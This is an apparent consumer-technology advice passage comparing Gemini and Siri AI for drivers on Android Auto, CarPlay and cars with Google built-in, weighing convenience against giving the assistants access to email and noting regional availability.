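**An Android user who relies on Gmail** has the easiest choice. Gemini on Android Auto can find a booking and start the route, and Google already stores the user's email. They still have to decide whether those answers are worth letting Google use their inbox in new ways. Someone who needs one address a week could type it into Maps before leaving, without connecting any apps. A person who drives between appointments all day has much more to gain, and could connect only Workspace.

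Google doesn't offer Personal Intelligence in the United Kingdom. The same driver there could get Siri AI by switching to an iPhone, but typing in the address before setting off is free.

**An iPhone user with a Google account** can use Gemini, Siri AI or both. On a recent iPhone, Siri AI is the better one to try first if it has access to the right data. It searches Apple's Mail app, so it should be able to find emails from a Gmail account added to Mail, and probably events from a Google calendar added to Apple's Calendar. If the user reads Gmail only in Google's app, Siri AI may not find a booking sent to that account.

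A driver can quickly compare the assistants while parked by asking each for the address of the next hotel, then asking Siri to navigate there. If both find the address, Siri AI saves the driver from opening an app and repeating it. Gemini is more attractive to someone who wants to talk through long email threads, has an iPhone 14, or lives in an EU country where Siri AI isn't available yet. Using both lets two companies handle the same email, so there should be a reason to add the second.

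A driver who wants voice control of the car without sharing email should consider the vehicle before the assistant, because the controls vary by manufacturer and model. In a supported car with Google built-in, Gemini can adjust the heat without a connected inbox. To avoid sharing email, the driver should leave Personal Intelligence off when Google brings it to these cars. Anyone buying a car for its voice control should try the exact commands at the dealer's.

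Gemini on CarPlay is the wrong choice for this driver because it can access the driver's email but can't control the heating. If the driver mainly wants hands-free calls, music and directions, the older Siri already handles those. An iPhone owner who doesn't want Siri AI to search personal data can stay off the waiting list.
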